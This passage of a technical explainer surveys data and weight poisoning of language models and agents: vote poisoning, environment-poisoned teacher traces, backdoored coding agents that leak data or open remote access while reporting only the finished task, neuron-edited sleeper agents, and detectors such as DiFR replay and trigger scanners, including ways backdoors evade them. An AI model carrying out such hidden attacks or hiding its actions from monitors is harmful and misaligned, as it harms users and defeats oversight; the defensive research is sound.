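P_old and P_new are the probabilities of the answer before training and now, so r is positive if the answer has become more likely. The vote f is +1 or −1. The term z measures how much the model's answers to that question have changed overall, β sets how strongly training responds, and σ turns the result into a number between 0 and 1. Training reduces the loss by making upvoted answers more likely and downvoted ones less likely. The formula does not depend on whether the answer is true or on how many votes came from the same person.

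The researchers used Zephyr-7B-beta, an open model with seven billion parameters. After training, they gave it questions with one true and one false answer and recorded how often it assigned the false one a higher probability:

| Planted content | Attacker's votes | Ordinary votes | False answer preferred without the attack | With the attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facts about invented things | 200 | 1,800 | 5% | 51% |
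| The same, with the target question added to the attacker's request | 200 | 1,800 | 5% | 65% |
| False financial news | 1,000 | 2,000 | 27% | 85% |
| False financial news | 1,000 | 10,000 | 32% | 73% |
| Insecure programming code | 2,000 | 3,000 | 0–3% | 53% |

For comparison, an attacker who could write the training examples directly reached 97% on the invented facts, also with 200 examples. (The paper gives the starting rate for these facts as 5% in one place and 0.05% in another, but both are small next to the increase.) Scores on a short general-knowledge test barely changed after the attacks with false facts and news, so a provider who checked only those scores would have missed the attacks.

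A score of 51% means that the model was about as likely to prefer the false statement as the true one, not that it brings up the false statement unprompted in half of its conversations. Dilution helped less than one might expect, since five times as many ordinary votes reduced success on the false news only from 85% to 73%.

That may be partly because the researchers simulated ordinary votes with a dataset on which Zephyr had already trained, chosen because it would barely change the model. Fresh votes from real users might counteract the attacker's votes more strongly. The attacker's votes also made up at least 9% of the data in every case in the table. One person would find it much harder to reach that share on a service with millions of voters, particularly if the service limited how many votes from each account it used for training.

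The fraudulent supplier can't rate the payments agent's answers, but a clerk who clicks "thumbs up" after a payment to the wrong account would give the rating the supplier wants.

### Poisoning the agent that collects training data

An attacker may not need an account on the service either. Developers often train a small, cheap agent by letting a larger model, the teacher, carry out tasks and then training the small model, the student, to imitate its traces. Boisvert, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Malice in Agentland*, tested three ways of using this process to give the student a backdoor:

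- In **direct poisoning**, the attacker supplies some of the traces.
- With a **backdoored base model**, the attacker publishes a model, and the developer trains it further on clean data.
- In **environment poisoning**, the attacker controls only a web page or tool that the teacher uses while it collects traces.

Environment poisoning is the new one, and the one most relevant to agents. The attacker adds two things to the page's ordinary content o: a trigger t and a hidden instruction j. The teacher therefore observes

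o† = (o, t, j)

If the teacher obeys the instruction and takes the attacker's action a†, the trace contains the pair (o†, a†), and the student learns from it to respond to such a page with a†. The prompt injection changed the teacher's behavior in one session, but the student's learned response is stored in its weights and is therefore present in every session that uses them.

The researchers used two benchmarks. In τ-Bench, an agent serves an online shop's customers by calling tools, and the attacker controlled one of the tools. In WebArena, an agent works on websites, and the attacker hid text on their pages. In both, the attacker wanted the agent to send private information, such as the customer's details or the user's goal, to an outside server.

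In WebArena, 1,242 poisoned examples reached the training set despite quality control. Hundreds of agents, all running on a Llama model with 70 billion parameters, explored the websites. Another copy of the model wrote a goal to fit what each agent had done. A third copy scored the results and kept only traces that made sense.

| | τ-Bench, Qwen 2.5 (7B) | WebArena, Llama 3.1 (8B) |
|---|---|---|
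| Poisoned examples | 200 of 4,000 (5%) | 1,242 of about 54,000 (2.3%) |
| Leaked data, before training | 17% | 41% |
| Leaked data, after training | 100% | 92% |
| Completed tasks, before training | 23% | 0.6% |
| Completed tasks, after training | 44% | 16% |

The researchers tested the students with the same hidden instruction that had fooled the teacher, so part of what they measured is ordinary prompt injection, and the leak rates before training are needed as a baseline. Training on the poisoned traces clearly made the students more vulnerable, but it also made them much better at using tools, and a more capable agent may be better at carrying out an injected instruction. Comparing them with students trained only on clean traces would have separated the effect of the poison from the effect of better tool use.

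Direct poisoning didn't have this problem, because its trigger was harmless-looking text with no instruction in it. With 5% of the τ-Bench examples poisoned, the seven-billion-parameter student leaked data in 99.7% of the tasks where the trigger appeared. The 14- and 32-billion-parameter models did the same, while the three-billion-parameter model leaked in 47%.

The developer would probably be pleased with the poisoned student, which completed 35% of its τ-Bench tasks, compared with 23% for the untrained model. A student trained on clean data completed 42%, but each figure has a margin of almost three percentage points, so the gap could be due to chance. Most developers also wouldn't have a clean version for comparison.

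The attack also depends on what the agent can do. The researchers gave the web agent a tool for contacting outside servers, which it wouldn't otherwise have had. When they changed the attacker's goal to making the agent visit a particular website, the attack worked in 69% of cases, but the agent completed only 5% of its tasks, a failure rate that a developer would notice.

### Screening the data, or training again

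Boisvert and colleagues ran the training data through four guard models, which are language models trained to recognise harmful content. On the directly poisoned data, none of them caught more than 8% of the poison. Results on the data from environment poisoning varied more:

| Guard model | WebArena: poison caught | WebArena: harmless flagged | τ-Bench: poison caught | τ-Bench: harmless flagged |
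|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite Guardian | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0.9% |
| AprielGuard | 69.3% | 0% | 9.7% | 6.5% |
| Qwen3Guard | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0.4% |
| GPT-OSS-Safeguard | 6.6% | 6.0% | 20.8% | 50.3% |

GPT-OSS-Safeguard flagged half of the harmless shop conversations because they contain addresses and card numbers. The researchers think the two models that caught nothing were themselves misled by the hidden instruction. More generally, these models check for content that is harmful by itself, but sending a customer's address can be correct in one task and a leak in another.

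AprielGuard's 69% on WebArena is a good result, and Boisvert and colleagues may be too quick to dismiss it. Filtering with AprielGuard would leave a little under 400 poisoned examples. Boisvert and colleagues call this enough because 225 was the smallest number that had any effect in their direct-poisoning tests on WebArena, but they needed about 450 for a leak rate of 99%. They didn't train a student on the filtered data, so nobody knows how well the attack would have worked.

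Two guards that monitored the student while it worked didn't help much either, reducing the leak rate on WebArena from 92% to 85% at best. A method that looks for unusual changes in the weights flagged every attack, but it also flagged at least 97% of harmless tasks.

Continued training on clean data, another possible defence, did not remove the backdoor. After 1,000 to 5,000 clean examples, the backdoored base models still leaked data more than 90% of the time on τ-Bench. On WebArena they leaked every time, even though the clean data was the same dataset with the poison removed.

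This was a hard test for the defence because the base models had trained on data in which 25% or 50% of the examples were poisoned, compared with 2.3% and 5% in the environment-poisoning tests. On τ-Bench, the clean training also adjusted the weights in much smaller steps than the poisoned training had. A weaker backdoor or stronger clean training might give a different result. But the failure isn't unique to this experiment. Microsoft points out that Anthropic had already found backdoors that survived several kinds of safety training.

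Reinforcement learning didn't remove the backdoor either. The researchers used a method called GRPO, in which the model attempts each task several times and training compares the attempts:

advantage = (reward − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely. The model practised on 200 clean shop tasks and got a reward for completing each one. Its success rate rose from 35% to 45%, while its leak rate stayed between 99.6% and 99.7%. The trigger never appeared during practice, so there were no leaks for training to discourage. Even if the trigger had appeared, an attempt that leaked data and completed the task would have earned the full reward.

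Developers who build on someone else's model may inherit a backdoor from it. According to The Indian Express, Cursor built both Composer 2 and Composer 2.5 on Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. There is no suggestion that Kimi has a backdoor, but if it had one, Cursor's own training might not have removed it. The Decoder's *Cursor announces its own AI model, a new Git platform* reports that Cursor was training its next model from scratch, which avoids the risk of inheriting a backdoor.

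### Microsoft's research on coding agents

A backdoor can do more damage in a coding agent, which often runs commands on its user's computer. In November 2026, Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues warned in *Trained to betray* that poisoned datasets and checkpoints could make such agents run an attacker's code. Three of them also worked with Northeastern University on a detailed study. *Kerkoporta* (Syros, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026) describes how that study put backdoors in two open-weight Qwen3.5 models. The models have four and nine billion parameters and are small enough to run on an ordinary computer.

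The attacker in this study trains a model with a backdoor and publishes it as a useful coding assistant. The backdoor activates when something the agent reads, such as a file name, contains a trigger. The agent then makes a tool call that deletes the user's files, leaks the commands the user types or opens the computer to remote access. The leak and the remote access don't interrupt the task, so the agent can complete it and report only the completed task.

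The researchers started with about 2,400 coding tasks that a larger model had solved correctly. They added poisoned examples equal to 25% or 50% of that number. Each one came with a clean twin, which had the same context but no trigger and no attack, so that the model would learn to react to the trigger and nothing else. They then tested the models on tasks like those in the training data and on five real software projects the models hadn't trained on:

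| Model | Poison added | Attack success, familiar tasks | Attack success, unfamiliar projects |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion parameters | 25% | 86–95% | 33–63% |
| 4 billion parameters | 50% | 86–95% | 84–95% |
| 9 billion parameters | 25% | 95–100% | 49–58% |
| 9 billion parameters | 50% | 94–100% | 84–94% |

The ranges cover the three kinds of attack. The models almost never attacked without the trigger. The 25% backdoors looked almost as reliable as the 50% ones on familiar tasks, but tests on new projects showed a larger gap.

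The backdoor depended on the model reasoning about it openly. The poisoned examples included a line of reasoning in which the model acknowledges the trigger. When the researchers left this line out, the attack's success rate on unfamiliar projects fell from 95% to 1% in one case and from 84% to 0% in the other. Someone reading the model's reasoning would therefore have a fair chance of noticing the attack. However, Syros and colleagues cite other research that trained models to carry out an attack while their reasoning looked harmless, so future attacks may not have this weakness.

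Poisoned training made both models worse at ordinary coding, so the researchers used a short round of reinforcement learning to repair them. The backdoor survived this repair, and the smaller model's attack success rate went from 94.8% to 96.2%. That model scored 31% on a test of terminal tasks before poisoning, 24% after poisoning, and 36% after the repair.

The repair worked less well than Syros and colleagues suggest. They say it recovers most or all of the loss, but the larger model scored 54% on a standard software engineering test before the attack and 47% both after the attack and after the repair. Most of the remaining gap comes from tasks that ran out of time, which a user would count as failures. The original models didn't get the extra training, so the smaller model's gain on terminal tasks doesn't show that a backdoored model can beat a clean one given equal training.

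How often the backdoor works depends heavily on the agent software. The researchers prepared the poisoned examples with Claude Code. In one comparison, the backdoor worked 97% and 91% of the time in Claude Code, 74% and 77% in the open-source agent Pi, and 37% and 63% in OpenAI's Codex. They also built a version that attacks only if the software offers a tool that Claude Code has. It succeeded in 63% and 95% of tests with the tool and in none without it. So a company that tests a downloaded model in one agent and then uses it in another could miss the backdoor.

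An attacker with write access to a checkpoint can poison the model without training it. Microsoft's *Detecting sleeper agents hiding in AI model neurons* (2026) reports that editing fewer than ten neurons, the small computing units that make up a model, could turn a capable agent into a sleeper agent. According to Help Net Security's *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents* (2026), the researchers chose neurons that rarely activate and reprogrammed them to recognise a trigger and output the attacker's command. In one example, a change of date set off the attack.

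Microsoft hasn't seen anyone use this technique in a real attack. The attacker needs access to the stored weights, for example through a stolen account or a compromised storage system, and can target models a company has built itself as well as ones it has downloaded. Screening the training data can't prevent the attack, because it doesn't involve that data.

### How many poisoned examples it takes

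*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly et al., 2025) reports that about 250 poisoned documents were enough to create a backdoor in every model trained from scratch, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters. The largest model trained on more than 20 times as much data as the smallest, so in these experiments an attacker did not need to control a fixed percentage of the training data.

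The main test used a very simple backdoor, which made the model produce gibberish when the prompt contained a trigger phrase. Gibberish is easy to measure and probably easy to learn. An agent with a backdoor useful to an attacker has to recognise the trigger, choose the right tool, fill in the attacker's details and, ideally for the attacker, carry on with its work. We can't infer from the gibberish result how many poisoned examples it would take to train that behaviour.

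Later work suggests that a small number of poisoned examples can still be enough. In the direct-poisoning tests by Boisvert and colleagues on τ-Bench, 40 poisoned examples had no effect, 80 produced a leak rate of 1%, and 100 produced 97%. The jump probably depends on details of the training, so 80 isn't a reliable safe limit. Help Net Security's *The AI backdoor your security stack is not built to see* describes an attack that needs as few as 90 examples. AISLE's *The Model That Fixes Your Code Might Hack the Linux Kernel* mentions a code model that acquired a backdoor from about 20 examples out of 450,000.

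Syros and colleagues conclude, by contrast, that reliable backdoors in modern coding agents take more than a few poisoned examples. The lower poisoning rate they tested amounts to about 600 examples, and the resulting backdoor failed about half the time on unfamiliar projects. They didn't test smaller numbers, so their study doesn't establish a minimum.

The results conflict less than they seem to, because the studies tested backdoors under different conditions. Boisvert and colleagues mostly tested models on the same kind of task as the training data. When they trained models on shop tasks with 5% poison and tested them on airline bookings, the seven-billion-parameter model still leaked data 82% of the time, but the three-billion-parameter model did so only 1% of the time. The type of trigger also matters. On WebArena, with 5% poison, a trigger in normal English worked 98% of the time, while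 a string of random-looking codes worked 8% of the time. A backdoor seems to need more poisoned examples if it has to work in a new setting or with an unusual trigger.

All these numbers refer to examples that reach the training set, and an attacker who can only send emails will lose many along the way. In an invented example, the attacker sends the false bank notice to payment agents at many companies, and 2,000 sessions end with a wrong payment. The vendor's selection rule accepts 60% of them, a filter removes 70% of those, and the vendor trains on a random tenth of what remains:

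2,000 × 0.6 × 0.3 × 0.1 = 36

That is below the 40 examples that had no effect on τ-Bench. Without the filter, 120 would get through, which is more than the 100 that were enough there. A filter that misses nearly a third of the poison can therefore still prevent the attack from working, unless the attacker sends more emails.

One email can also produce many training examples. If the agent saves the bank notice in memory, every later session in which it retrieves the notice and pays the wrong account adds another trace. A company that trains on its agent's sessions should therefore exclude the session in which the email arrived and every session that used the poisoned memory.

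## How to test whether the weights were changed

If the payments agent still accepts the false account number after the company has cleaned its memory and emptied its caches, the problem may be in the weights. There are three possibilities, and each needs its own test. Someone may have altered the stored checkpoint, the server may be running a different checkpoint, or the approved checkpoint may have learned from poisoned data before it was approved.

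### Comparing the stored files with the approved ones

If the company recorded the checkpoint's cryptographic hash when it approved the model, it can compute the hash again and compare the two. Changing even one bit of the file changes the hash, and nobody knows a practical way to make a different file with the same SHA-256 hash. A match means the file is identical, which rules out even an edit to a few neurons.

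A model consists of many files, so developers list the files' hashes in a manifest and sign it. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group, has a specification for this called OpenSSF Model Signing, which covers the files in a model's directory (*Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving*, 2026). The developer can sign with a private key or by logging in with an existing account. If the developer logs in, Sigstore, an open-source signing system, ties the signature to the signer's identity and records both in a transparency log (*Sentry*, 2025). Before loading the model, the operator checks the signature, recomputes the hashes and compares them with the manifest.

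The manifest should cover everything that affects the model's output:

| File | What it does | What an attacker could do by changing it |
|---|---|---|
| Base weights | Define the model | Add a backdoor |
| Adapter | Adds a small set of extra weights to the base model | Change the model's behaviour while the base weights still match |
| Tokenizer | Splits text into tokens | Make the model read one word as another |
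| Chat template | Arranges the system message, conversation and tool results into one prompt | Insert an instruction into some or all prompts |
| Configuration and code | Tell the server what to load and how to run it | Load a different adapter or change how the server picks tokens |

Developers often sign only some of the files in a model release. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) describes an attack that works through templates and other files the signature doesn't cover. Signing the whole release and checking the signature when the model runs would prevent that attack, but public model collections rarely do this because people treat templates as files they can freely edit. The check should also reject any file that isn't listed in the manifest, since an attacker might add an adapter without changing the existing files.

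NVIDIA signs the models in its catalogue, but *Cold-Start Model Delivery* found that operators have to set up their own signature checks for model downloads. Large models take a long time to hash. *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (2025) notes that some exceed a terabyte, and that a model needs new hashes and a new signature each time it is converted.

Quantisation, a common conversion, rounds the weights to fewer bits so that the model needs less memory. The resulting file can't match the original's hash, a problem that *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (2026) discusses. The company can solve this by doing the conversion itself from the verified original and signing the result.

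A signature doesn't help if the attacker can sign too. The LiteLLM attackers had stolen the passwords for publishing releases. Someone with a developer's signing credentials could similarly sign a poisoned checkpoint, though a transparency log would at least show a signature that the developer didn't make. The investigator should also compute the hashes on a separate machine, because an attacker who controls the server can make it report any hash.

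### Attesting the running model

An attestation from the hardware can show what the server loaded, which may not be the correct file on disk. Like the AEGIS router's attestation, it should contain the hash of the program, a fresh random number and the certificate of the current connection, but it also needs the hashes of all the model files. The company compares the hashes with its signed manifest. Without the certificate, the orchestration layer could present an attestation from one server and get its answers from another.

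Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *AttestLLM*, built a system for models on phones and similar devices, where a reseller might replace the manufacturer's model. These devices have a small enclave, known as a trusted execution environment, but on most of them it holds only 10 to 32 megabytes, far too little for a language model. AttestLLM enlarges it, but still checks only a few randomly chosen layers at a time, looking for a watermark that the manufacturer has built into each. If the model has L layers, the attacker has changed t of them, and each check covers k layers, the chance of missing the change in r checks is

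P(missed) = ( C(L − t, k) / C(L, k) )ʳ

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b layers from a. With 32 layers, one changed layer and four layers per check, a single check misses the change 87.5% of the time. After 20 checks the figure is 7%, and after 50 it is 0.1%.

This calculation assumes that a changed layer always fails its check. A watermark is much less sensitive to changes than a hash, so it might still be readable after an edit to a few neurons. AttestLLM also blocks the model if anything modifies the memory that holds it, but it relies on the operating system to do this. A company with a model server needs to decide whether it trusts its own administrators with that operating system. It also has to trust the hardware maker, whichever design it uses.

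### Replaying a response with DiFR

The company can also run a replay test, which compares the server's output with that of a trusted copy of the checkpoint. An exact match is rarely possible, because computers round as they add, so (a + b) + c can differ very slightly from a + (b + c). The order in which a GPU adds numbers depends on the type of chip, the software and how many other requests it is handling. When two tokens are almost tied, a tiny difference can change which one the model picks, and the rest of the answer may then differ too. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites a test in which one model answered the same prompt 1,000 times with random sampling switched off and gave 80 different answers.

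In normal use, servers also pick tokens partly at random. The random numbers come from a generator that starts from a number called the seed, so anyone with the same seed can reproduce them. DiFR uses this as follows:

1. The server records the prompt, the seed and the tokens of its response.
2. The verifier feeds the prompt and the recorded response into a trusted copy of the model in one pass. It doesn't write a new answer, so one early difference can't throw off everything after it.
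3. At each position, the model gives every possible token i a score ℓᵢ. The verifier uses the seed to regenerate the random noise gᵢ and computes

   zᵢ = ℓᵢ + T × gᵢ

   where T is the temperature, a setting for how much randomness to allow. An honest server picks the token with the highest z.
4. The verifier subtracts the z of the token the server picked from the highest z. This margin is 0 if the two agree. The verifier caps very large margins.
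5. It averages the margins over many tokens and compares the result with honest runs on known hardware.

In an invented example, the temperature is 1 and the next token is a digit of the supplier's account number. The digit 4 has a score of 9.0 and noise of 0.3, giving 9.3. The digit 7 has a score of 5.0 and noise of 0.8, giving 5.8. If the server's response has a 7 in that position, the margin is 9.3 − 5.8 = 3.5. Rounding is very unlikely to explain a margin that large, since only about one token in 1,000 had a margin above 0.2 in honest runs of Qwen3-8B.

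Karvonen and colleagues tested DiFR on three open models with 8 to 30 billion parameters. In matching set-ups, more than 98% of tokens were identical. The table shows how well DiFR detected four changes in the largest model, the hardest case. The figures are the chance that a batch of tokens from the changed set-up looks more suspicious than an honest batch, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect:

| Change | 100 tokens | 300 tokens | 1,000 tokens | 3,000 tokens | 10,000 tokens |
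|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong seed | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Weights rounded to 4 bits | 0.98 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| KV cache rounded to 8 bits | 0.83 | 0.92 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Temperature of 1.1 instead of 1.0 | 0.53 | 0.56 | 0.62 | 0.70 | 0.77 |

The temperature change is hard to see here because the honest runs came from different types of hardware, which widened the range of normal results. When the verifier used the same hardware and software as the server, a few thousand tokens were enough to detect the change.

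None of these changes is a poisoned checkpoint. DiFR would probably detect a fine-tuned checkpoint, because fine-tuning tends to shift the scores on all kinds of prompts. But if an attacker edits a few neurons that almost never activate, the scores on ordinary requests may stay the same, and DiFR might miss the edit even after checking a million tokens of normal traffic.

The investigator should replay the session that went wrong on a trusted copy of the approved checkpoint. If the copy picks the same tokens, including the false account number, then swapped weights aren't needed to explain the payment. The number came from something in the prompt, or the approved checkpoint itself is poisoned. If the copy scores other tokens far above the ones in the account number, something else produced that part of the response, such as different weights, a poisoned cache or a router that edited the answer.

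The investigator should look at individual margins, since an average can hide a single wrong digit. Karvonen and colleagues simulated a fault that picked one token in 100 at random from the two most likely tokens. On the largest model, the average margin didn't reveal the fault, but a measure that used only the most extreme margins detected it perfectly with 10,000 tokens.

The replay also has to run somewhere the attacker can't reach. In *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025) propose a separate verification server in case an attacker controls the one that answers requests. The attacker they consider steals the weights by hiding them in ordinary responses. They estimate that replay would lengthen the theft of a one-terabyte model from about a day to more than 200 days. Theft remains possible because the check tolerates rounding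 differences, which lets small changes to the responses pass. Someone tampering with answers could also exploit this tolerance, but a wrong account number would be hard to hide this way because it usually needs several unlikely digits.

### Fingerprints and cryptographic proofs

In Activation-DiFR, a second method by Karvonen and colleagues, the server compresses the model's internal values for a token into a few numbers and sends them with each response. The verifier computes the same numbers on a trusted copy of the model and compares them. This method doesn't need a shared seed and needs far fewer tokens than the first. It detected 4-bit rounding in the largest model almost perfectly from two tokens, and 8-bit rounding of the KV cache from 16 tokens.

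Fingerprints don't show that the model generated the text, which is a serious weakness in a poisoning case. An attacker could write a response with the false account number, run the approved model over it and send the resulting fingerprint, which would be correct.

A zero-knowledge proof lets the server prove that it did a calculation correctly without revealing the weights. The verifier doesn't have to repeat the calculation, but making the proof is slow. Karvonen and colleagues cite one system that takes about 44 minutes per token for a model with seven billion parameters.

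Baser, Sadeghi and colleagues (2026), in *TensorCommitments*, propose a compromise that needs much less computation. The server commits to its internal values with a short cryptographic tag that it can't later change, and the verifier asks it to open selected parts.

| Method | Cost to the server | Cost to the verifier | What the verifier has to trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiFR with a shared seed | Almost none | One pass through the model | Its own copy of the weights, and the records of the prompt and seed |
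| Activation fingerprints | Typically 5 to 20 bytes of extra data per token, often less than 1 with Activation-DiFR | One pass through the model | Its own copy of the weights, the record of the prompt, and that the model chose the tokens |
| Zero-knowledge proof | Minutes to most of an hour per token | A check of the proof, without running the model | The mathematics, and that the proof refers to the approved weights |
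| TensorCommitments | 0.97% more time | 0.12% of the time the answer took, without a GPU | Whoever ran the one-time set-up, and that the sampled checks didn't miss a change |

DiFR looks like the best choice for a company that hosts its own model, because the company already has the weights and can replay a small random sample of its traffic with little compute. TensorCommitments is more interesting for a customer without a GPU, but its protection against a wrong answer is statistical, and Baser and colleagues state that the commitments don't establish where something came from.

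### What a customer without the weights can test

If the hosted model is open-weight, the customer can download the weights and use DiFR without the provider's help by setting the temperature to zero. The customer then has no randomness to reproduce, so they only check whether the provider picked the highest-scoring token each time.

Karvonen and colleagues ran this test on five providers of Llama 3.1 8B in November 2025, with about 500,000 tokens from each. Groq and Silicon Flow were close to the versions they advertised. Hyperbolic, Cerebras and DeepInfra differed more from the reference, but Cerebras and DeepInfra used an older chat template with an older system prompt, which probably explains much of their difference. A provider could therefore fail the test without having changed the weights. A dishonest provider could also pass by running the right model only when a customer sets the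 temperature to zero.

A customer of a closed model has no copy of it on which to replay answers. The customer can instead save many answers to a fixed set of prompts and check later whether new answers follow the same statistical pattern. This kind of test is poor at detecting small changes. One version, which needs 100 reference answers per prompt and the scores from a local copy of the model, couldn't reliably detect that the weights had been rounded to 8 bits. Karvonen and colleagues also showed that a provider can fool a simple statistical test by adjusting the temperature. The test would normally miss a backdoor, because a backdoor doesn't change ordinary answers. If the test does find a difference, the provider may only have updated its model or system prompt.

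The customer can also ask the provider when it finished the checkpoint and whether it trains on customers' sessions. The customer has to take the provider's word for the answers, but they are evidence about whether the weights were changed, which none of these output tests can settle.

### When the developer approved a poisoned checkpoint

Suppose the agent read the false bank notice on 3 March 2026 and paid the wrong account the same day. Its vendor collected sessions for training until 10 March, trained a new checkpoint from 11 to 14 March, and signed it on 16 March. On 2 April, an investigator computes the hash of the company's copy, and it matches the hash of the signed checkpoint.

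The match shows that nobody has changed the file since 16 March. It can't show whether the 3 March session affected the weights, because the vendor recorded the hash after training. Attestation and replay would give clean results for the same reason. If the vendor had finished and signed the checkpoint on 1 March, the same match would rule out the email as a source of poison in the weights.

To find out whether the session was in the training data, the investigator needs data lineage, a record of what went into each checkpoint. It should list the exact version of each dataset, the hashes of its files, the training code, the dates and the parent checkpoint. *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* refers to the machine-learning bill of materials, a standard format for describing models and datasets.

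The parent checkpoint matters because later checkpoints inherit what it learned. If the vendor removes the session from its data on 20 March but continues training from the 14 March checkpoint, the session may still affect the new weights even though the new dataset is clean. The record also has to cover examples derived from the session. If a model turned the session into a synthetic exercise about paying suppliers, searching for the text of the email won't find that exercise.

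Lineage shows only exposure, and most single sessions change a model very little. To look for an effect, the investigator can give the suspect checkpoint and one from before 3 March the same tasks, including new emails that announce a change of bank. The investigator should compare what the agents do, because test scores reveal little. *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data* (2026) describes backdoored agent models that lost less than 1% on a standard conversation benchmark, although the trigger worked more than 94% of the time. With two-word triggers, these backdoors also activated on up to 0.3% of ordinary questions. At that rate, a backdoor would activate about 15 times in 5,000 ordinary tasks, so comparing the two checkpoints' tool calls on several thousand such tasks might expose it even if the investigator doesn't know the trigger.

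A difference between the two checkpoints could still come from other training data. The most direct test is to retrain from the last checkpoint before the exposure, once with the suspect sessions and once without them. Suppose the model trained with them pays a new account without confirmation in 38 of 100 test tasks, and the model trained without them does so in 6. If the gap persists when the vendor repeats both runs with different seeds, the sessions are very probably the cause. Only the vendor can run this test, and it is expensive for a large model.

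The model trained without the suspect sessions is also the natural replacement for the poisoned one. Training the poisoned model further on clean data is a poor substitute, because the backdoors in *Malice in Agentland* survived it. However, *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) cites a specialised method that made backdoors easier to remove in the models tested.

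### Scanning for an unknown trigger

Retraining without the suspect data only works if someone knows which data is suspect. A company that has downloaded a model usually doesn't, and has to search the finished model for a backdoor. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, describe a scanner from Microsoft that does this in four steps:

1. The scanner gives the model only the markers that normally come just before a user's message and lets it continue writing. It repeats this with 510 settings for picking tokens. Backdoored models tend to reproduce examples from their poisoned training data, often including the trigger.
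2. It looks for strings that keep recurring in the output.
3. It puts pieces of these strings in front of ordinary questions and scores them on three signs of a trigger. The model processes the string largely separately from the question, its output becomes more predictable, and its answer differs from the usual one.
4. It generates full answers with the ten best candidates and flags the model if any of them changes its behaviour enough.

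The scanner doesn't need to find the whole trigger, because many backdoors respond to part of it. In the smallest model, a single token from the five-token trigger activated the backdoor about half the time.

Bullwinkel and colleagues tested the scanner on models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters. It found 36 of the 41 backdoors (88%) that made the model repeat a fixed insult. It also found five of the six that made the model write insecure code, which are harder to detect because the output varies. When it missed a backdoor, it had either failed to pick out the trigger from the leaked text or ranked the trigger below the top ten.

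The scanner raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, which is encouraging, but the sample is small. A scanner that wrongly flagged 20% of clean models would flag none of 13 about 5.5% of the time (0.8¹³ ≈ 0.055). The 47 backdoored models covered only two triggers and two kinds of harm, so the detection rate could be quite different for others.

Only the first three steps of the scanner work without knowledge of what the backdoor does, although Bullwinkel and colleagues say this of the whole scanner. The fourth step uses a different measure for each kind of harm. For one kind it compares answers for similarity, and for the other it runs a code-security checker. For a payments agent, someone would have to write a measure that detects a changed account number in a tool call.

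Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, looks for the trigger without running the suspect model at all. The method requires the trusted base model and a few clean fine-tuned versions of it, which a company that trains its own checkpoints could make. For each token k in the vocabulary, it measures how strongly the changes to the weights act on that token:

σ(k) = ‖ΔW xₖ‖

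z(k) = ( σ(k) − μ(k) ) / s(k)

ΔW is the difference between the suspect's weights and the reference weights in one part of the model, and xₖ is the token's internal representation there. μ(k) and s(k) are the average and standard deviation of σ(k) when the method compares clean versions with each other. Adjusting for μ(k) and s(k) is essential because any fine-tuning changes some tokens more than others. The method reports the word-like token with the highest z in the early layers.

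For all 14 ordinary backdoors in two small models, the top token was part of the trigger. But the method was easy to evade. When Khilar trained two backdoored models to keep this measure low for their triggers, the method found neither trigger, and the backdoors worked as well as before. The models had fewer than half a billion parameters. Khilar also cites a different weight-based detector that was perfect at 1.5 billion parameters but only moderately better than guessing at seven billion.

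Neither method is well suited to a trigger that is a topic or situation rather than a fixed phrase. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) built such backdoors, including one that activates when a user gushes about Harry Potter. Microsoft's scanner depends on the model having memorised its poisoned data, but when they tried the scanner on a backdoor they had trained, they found only weak evidence of this memorisation.

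Their own method takes a clean public model and trains it to reproduce the suspect's internal values on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. The copy learns the suspect's normal behaviour but not the hidden one, so the two models disagree most on prompts near the trigger. On the Harry Potter triggers, the disagreement was about 200 standard deviations above normal. On similar prompts that didn't activate the backdoor, it was nearly four standard deviations above normal, which could lead an investigator to the topic. For another backdoor, the disagreement on similar prompts was only about half a standard deviation above normal, too little to notice. The researchers added some groups of prompts close to the triggers to the test set by hand, so an investigator who doesn't know what to look for may get worse results.

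Other kinds of backdoor are still hard to detect. Microsoft warns that its scanner may miss triggers inserted to identify a model, and that it doesn't work on models available only through an API. The *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026) describes backdoors that need one phrase in the system prompt and another in the user's message, so a search that tries one phrase at a time could fail. Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to work out triggers based on meaning when they already knew what the backdoor did, and succeeded with toy backdoors but not in more realistic settings.

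Khilar reviews proofs that, for some kinds of neural network, an attacker can construct weights with a backdoor that no efficient test of the weights will find. These proofs assume that the attacker writes the weights directly. An attacker who can only poison training data has less freedom, because the model must be able to learn the trigger from examples. Khilar cites an argument that, in that case, an investigator with the weights can recover the trigger. A clean scan is therefore somewhat more reassuring for a model that the company trained itself than for one that a stranger uploaded.

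### What a pass on each test shows

| Test | What a pass shows | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Hashes against a signed manifest | The stored files are the ones the signer approved | Whether the server loaded them, and whether the signer approved a poisoned model |
| Attestation of the model server | The server loaded the approved program and files | Later changes in memory, attacks on the hardware, and poison from training |
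| Replay with a shared seed | The approved checkpoint gives this response to this prompt | Poison in the prompt or the approved checkpoint, and triggers absent from the replayed requests |
| Activation fingerprint | The internal values fit the approved checkpoint and this text | Whether the model chose the text, and poison from training |
| Comparison of answers through an API | Ordinary answers follow the same pattern as before | Backdoors, small changes to the weights, and poison that was there from the start |
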